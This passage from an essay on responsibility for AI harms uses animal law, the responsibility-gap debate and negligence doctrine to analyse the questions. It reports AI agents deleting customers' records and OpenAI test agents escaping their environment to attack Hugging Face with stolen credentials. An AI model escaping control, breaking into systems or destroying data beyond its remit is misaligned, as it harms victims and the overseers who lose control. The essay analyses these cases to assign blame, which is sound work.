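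These findings describe how people judge, and people may judge badly. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in arguing that a person's responsibility does not shrink just because others are responsible too. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, neither is less responsible because of the other. Likewise, even if the software agent were culpable for deleting the records, its developer could still be fully to blame for releasing it without adequate safeguards.

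Compensation is different, because a court can divide a sum of money. Attention is also limited, so a journalist who devotes an article to a program's "confession" may have no room left for the decision to keep the backups in the same place as the data. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming an AI system could distract people from the real culprit, and that this is sometimes a good enough reason not to blame the system. But they think blaming it can still be right if no human is at fault, or if a victim needs support immediately and the human culprit isn't there.

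### Pigs, dogs and their owners

Medieval and early modern European courts sometimes tried animals for crimes. In 1457, a court at Savigny in Burgundy sentenced a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy. It spared her six piglets, though they had blood on them, because nobody had proved that they took part. The court considered carefully which pigs were involved, but showed less interest in whether a pig could have known that it shouldn't kill the boy.

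When an animal injures someone, modern courts consider whether its owner is liable. Under the traditional common-law rule, someone who keeps a dog that they know, or have reason to know, is unusually dangerous must compensate anyone it injures as a result, even if they took great care to restrain it. Lawyers sometimes call this the "one-bite rule", although an owner can learn that a dog is dangerous before it bites anyone, for example because it lunges at cyclists. An owner with no such warning may still be liable for negligence. Some places have stricter rules. California, for example, makes owners liable for most dog bites whether or not they had any warning.

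This rule makes an owner who had some warning of the danger liable even if they were careful afterwards, so liability under it doesn't establish blame. A court may also order a dangerous dog to be destroyed, but this removes the dog from use and doesn't imply that it deserved to die.

Some writers have suggested treating robots like animals in law, since both can do harm that nobody told them to do. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue against this in "Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals" (2018). Nobody designs an ordinary dog, so it makes sense to focus on the person who keeps and trains it. But people design a robot's body and software and decide how it will learn. The analogy with animals could obscure their part in its behaviour and put too much of the responsibility on its owner. Johnson and Verdicchio's argument requires only that a robot's designers have more to answer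 for than a dog breeder does, not that being designed exempts the robot from blame.

Developers train language models and can't predict everything they will do, which makes the analogy with animals a little more tempting. But a developer can test a model in thousands of simulated emergencies before release and later change every copy at once, and no breeder can do anything similar. If PocketOS counted as the "keeper" of the agent that deleted its customers' bookings, a rule modelled on dog ownership would make PocketOS answerable to those customers, although the companies that built the agent and the storage system had more power to prevent such deletions.

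### A gap in responsibility, or too much of it?

In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". In outline:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict or control.
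3. So neither of them is responsible for what it does as a result.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

If the principle is true, we could use it to reject the fourth step and fill some of these gaps. That would be little comfort to a victim, since the only culprit would be a program that has no money and may not understand what it did.

The third step is easier to attack. Alex Leveringhaus argues that people who knowingly run the risk of using an autonomous machine are responsible for the harm it causes. They may not know what the machine will do, but they are aware of that uncertainty. Similarly, a dog's owner can't predict which cyclist it will bite, but can still be at fault for letting it off the lead near a cycle path. Matthias's argument works best when a machine does something that nobody had reason to expect, after its makers have taken reasonable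 care.

Kiener thinks that even then there is no gap. In his view, people who helped to cause a harm, and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, are answerable for it even if they weren't at fault. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous for the driver to say that it had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he explain what happened and assure them that he took care. He owes them that answer even if he did take care and so isn't to blame.

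Kiener argues that harm from AI puts many people in the driver's position. In his example, an engineer, Carol, writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused an accident, but together they make the car skid and crash. Kiener thinks Carol, Dan and any testers, designers and safety consultants who contributed are each answerable for the whole crash. He calls this an abundance of responsibility and thinks the real problem is how to deal with it in practice.

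Shoemaker disagrees about the lorry driver, because nothing in the accident reflects badly on the driver's judgment. But even if Kiener is right, he hasn't closed the gap relevant to the principle, because he defines responsibility as answerability and separates it from blame. After a crash, a dozen people could owe the victims an explanation and all have a good one, in which case nobody would be to blame. Careful people do sometimes cause terrible accidents, so this needn't be a defect in anyone's theory.

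### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI.

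In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta blames OpenAI for the attack and rejects the idea that the story is one of "rogue" machines. He alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. He calls it "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew that its models could be destructive and deceptive, removed safeguards from them for testing, and put them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to Bonta, OpenAI ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. He also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

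Bonta is suing OpenAI under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He wants the court to stop the practices he objects to, make OpenAI return money that people lost because of them, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. Although he isn't formally suing for negligence, many of his allegations describe it in the ordinary sense, since he says that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm and failed to take the precautions it should have taken. He also alleges that OpenAI knew about the danger and tested the models anyway, which, if true, would be closer to recklessness.

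Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If it did, and had shown that it could follow them, then OpenAI itself would be culpable under the principle. The principle applies regardless of implementation, so it covers a company, which consists of people, contracts and computers instead of neurons. Applying it to a company is less strange than applying it to software, because the people inside a company can read its policies and act on them. Stuart and Kneer's participants were willing to blame a company as much as a person.

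OpenAI has replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. If every major lab has identified the problem, that might show it is hard to solve, but it also suggests it was foreseeable. In American negligence law, following common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried them at the time, but the court held the owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

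### When the agent could have followed the rule

Evidence about whether a system could have followed a rule is relevant both to the system's own fault and to what its developer should have expected and could have prevented.

The agent that deletes customer records only when the disk is full isn't culpable if it can't follow the instruction in those conditions. But a developer who knew about this inability and released the agent anyway would be seriously at fault. A developer who didn't know might be at fault for not finding out, since people often run clear-outs because a disk is full.

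If the lapses are instead scattered over 5% of ordinary jobs, they may count as neglect under the principle. But the developer can predict that such an agent will almost certainly lapse at least once in 100 jobs, and so should have made sure that a single lapse couldn't destroy the records, for example by having the agent ask a person before deleting anything permanently. The agent and the developer could both be at fault, the agent for the lapse and the developer for not guarding against it.

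Even excellent test results may not clear the developer. Suppose the agent deletes no records in 10,000 test jobs. An agent with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of doing that, so the developer can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, the agent would delete records on about 300 of a million similar jobs run by customers. As in ordinary negligence law, whether the developer needs another safeguard depends on how much damage each deletion would do and how much it would cost to prevent.

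Successful tests can also show how little effort a precaution would have taken. In one of Anthropic's security tests, a model stopped its attack once researchers told it clearly that it had no authorisation. If one sentence would have been enough in a real incident, whoever wrote the instructions will find it harder to argue that preventing the harm would have been too difficult. They might still have a defence if nobody could reasonably have thought of adding the sentence beforehand. American courts generally don't allow plaintiffs to prove negligence by pointing to repairs that a defendant made after an accident, partly because allowing it would discourage people from making repairs.

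The same reasoning applies to the dog. If it has left food alone on thirty evenings, its owner has some reason to trust it with a plate of cheese. But if it has only done so while somebody was watching, an owner who goes out and leaves a birthday cake on the floor is solely to blame if the dog eats it.
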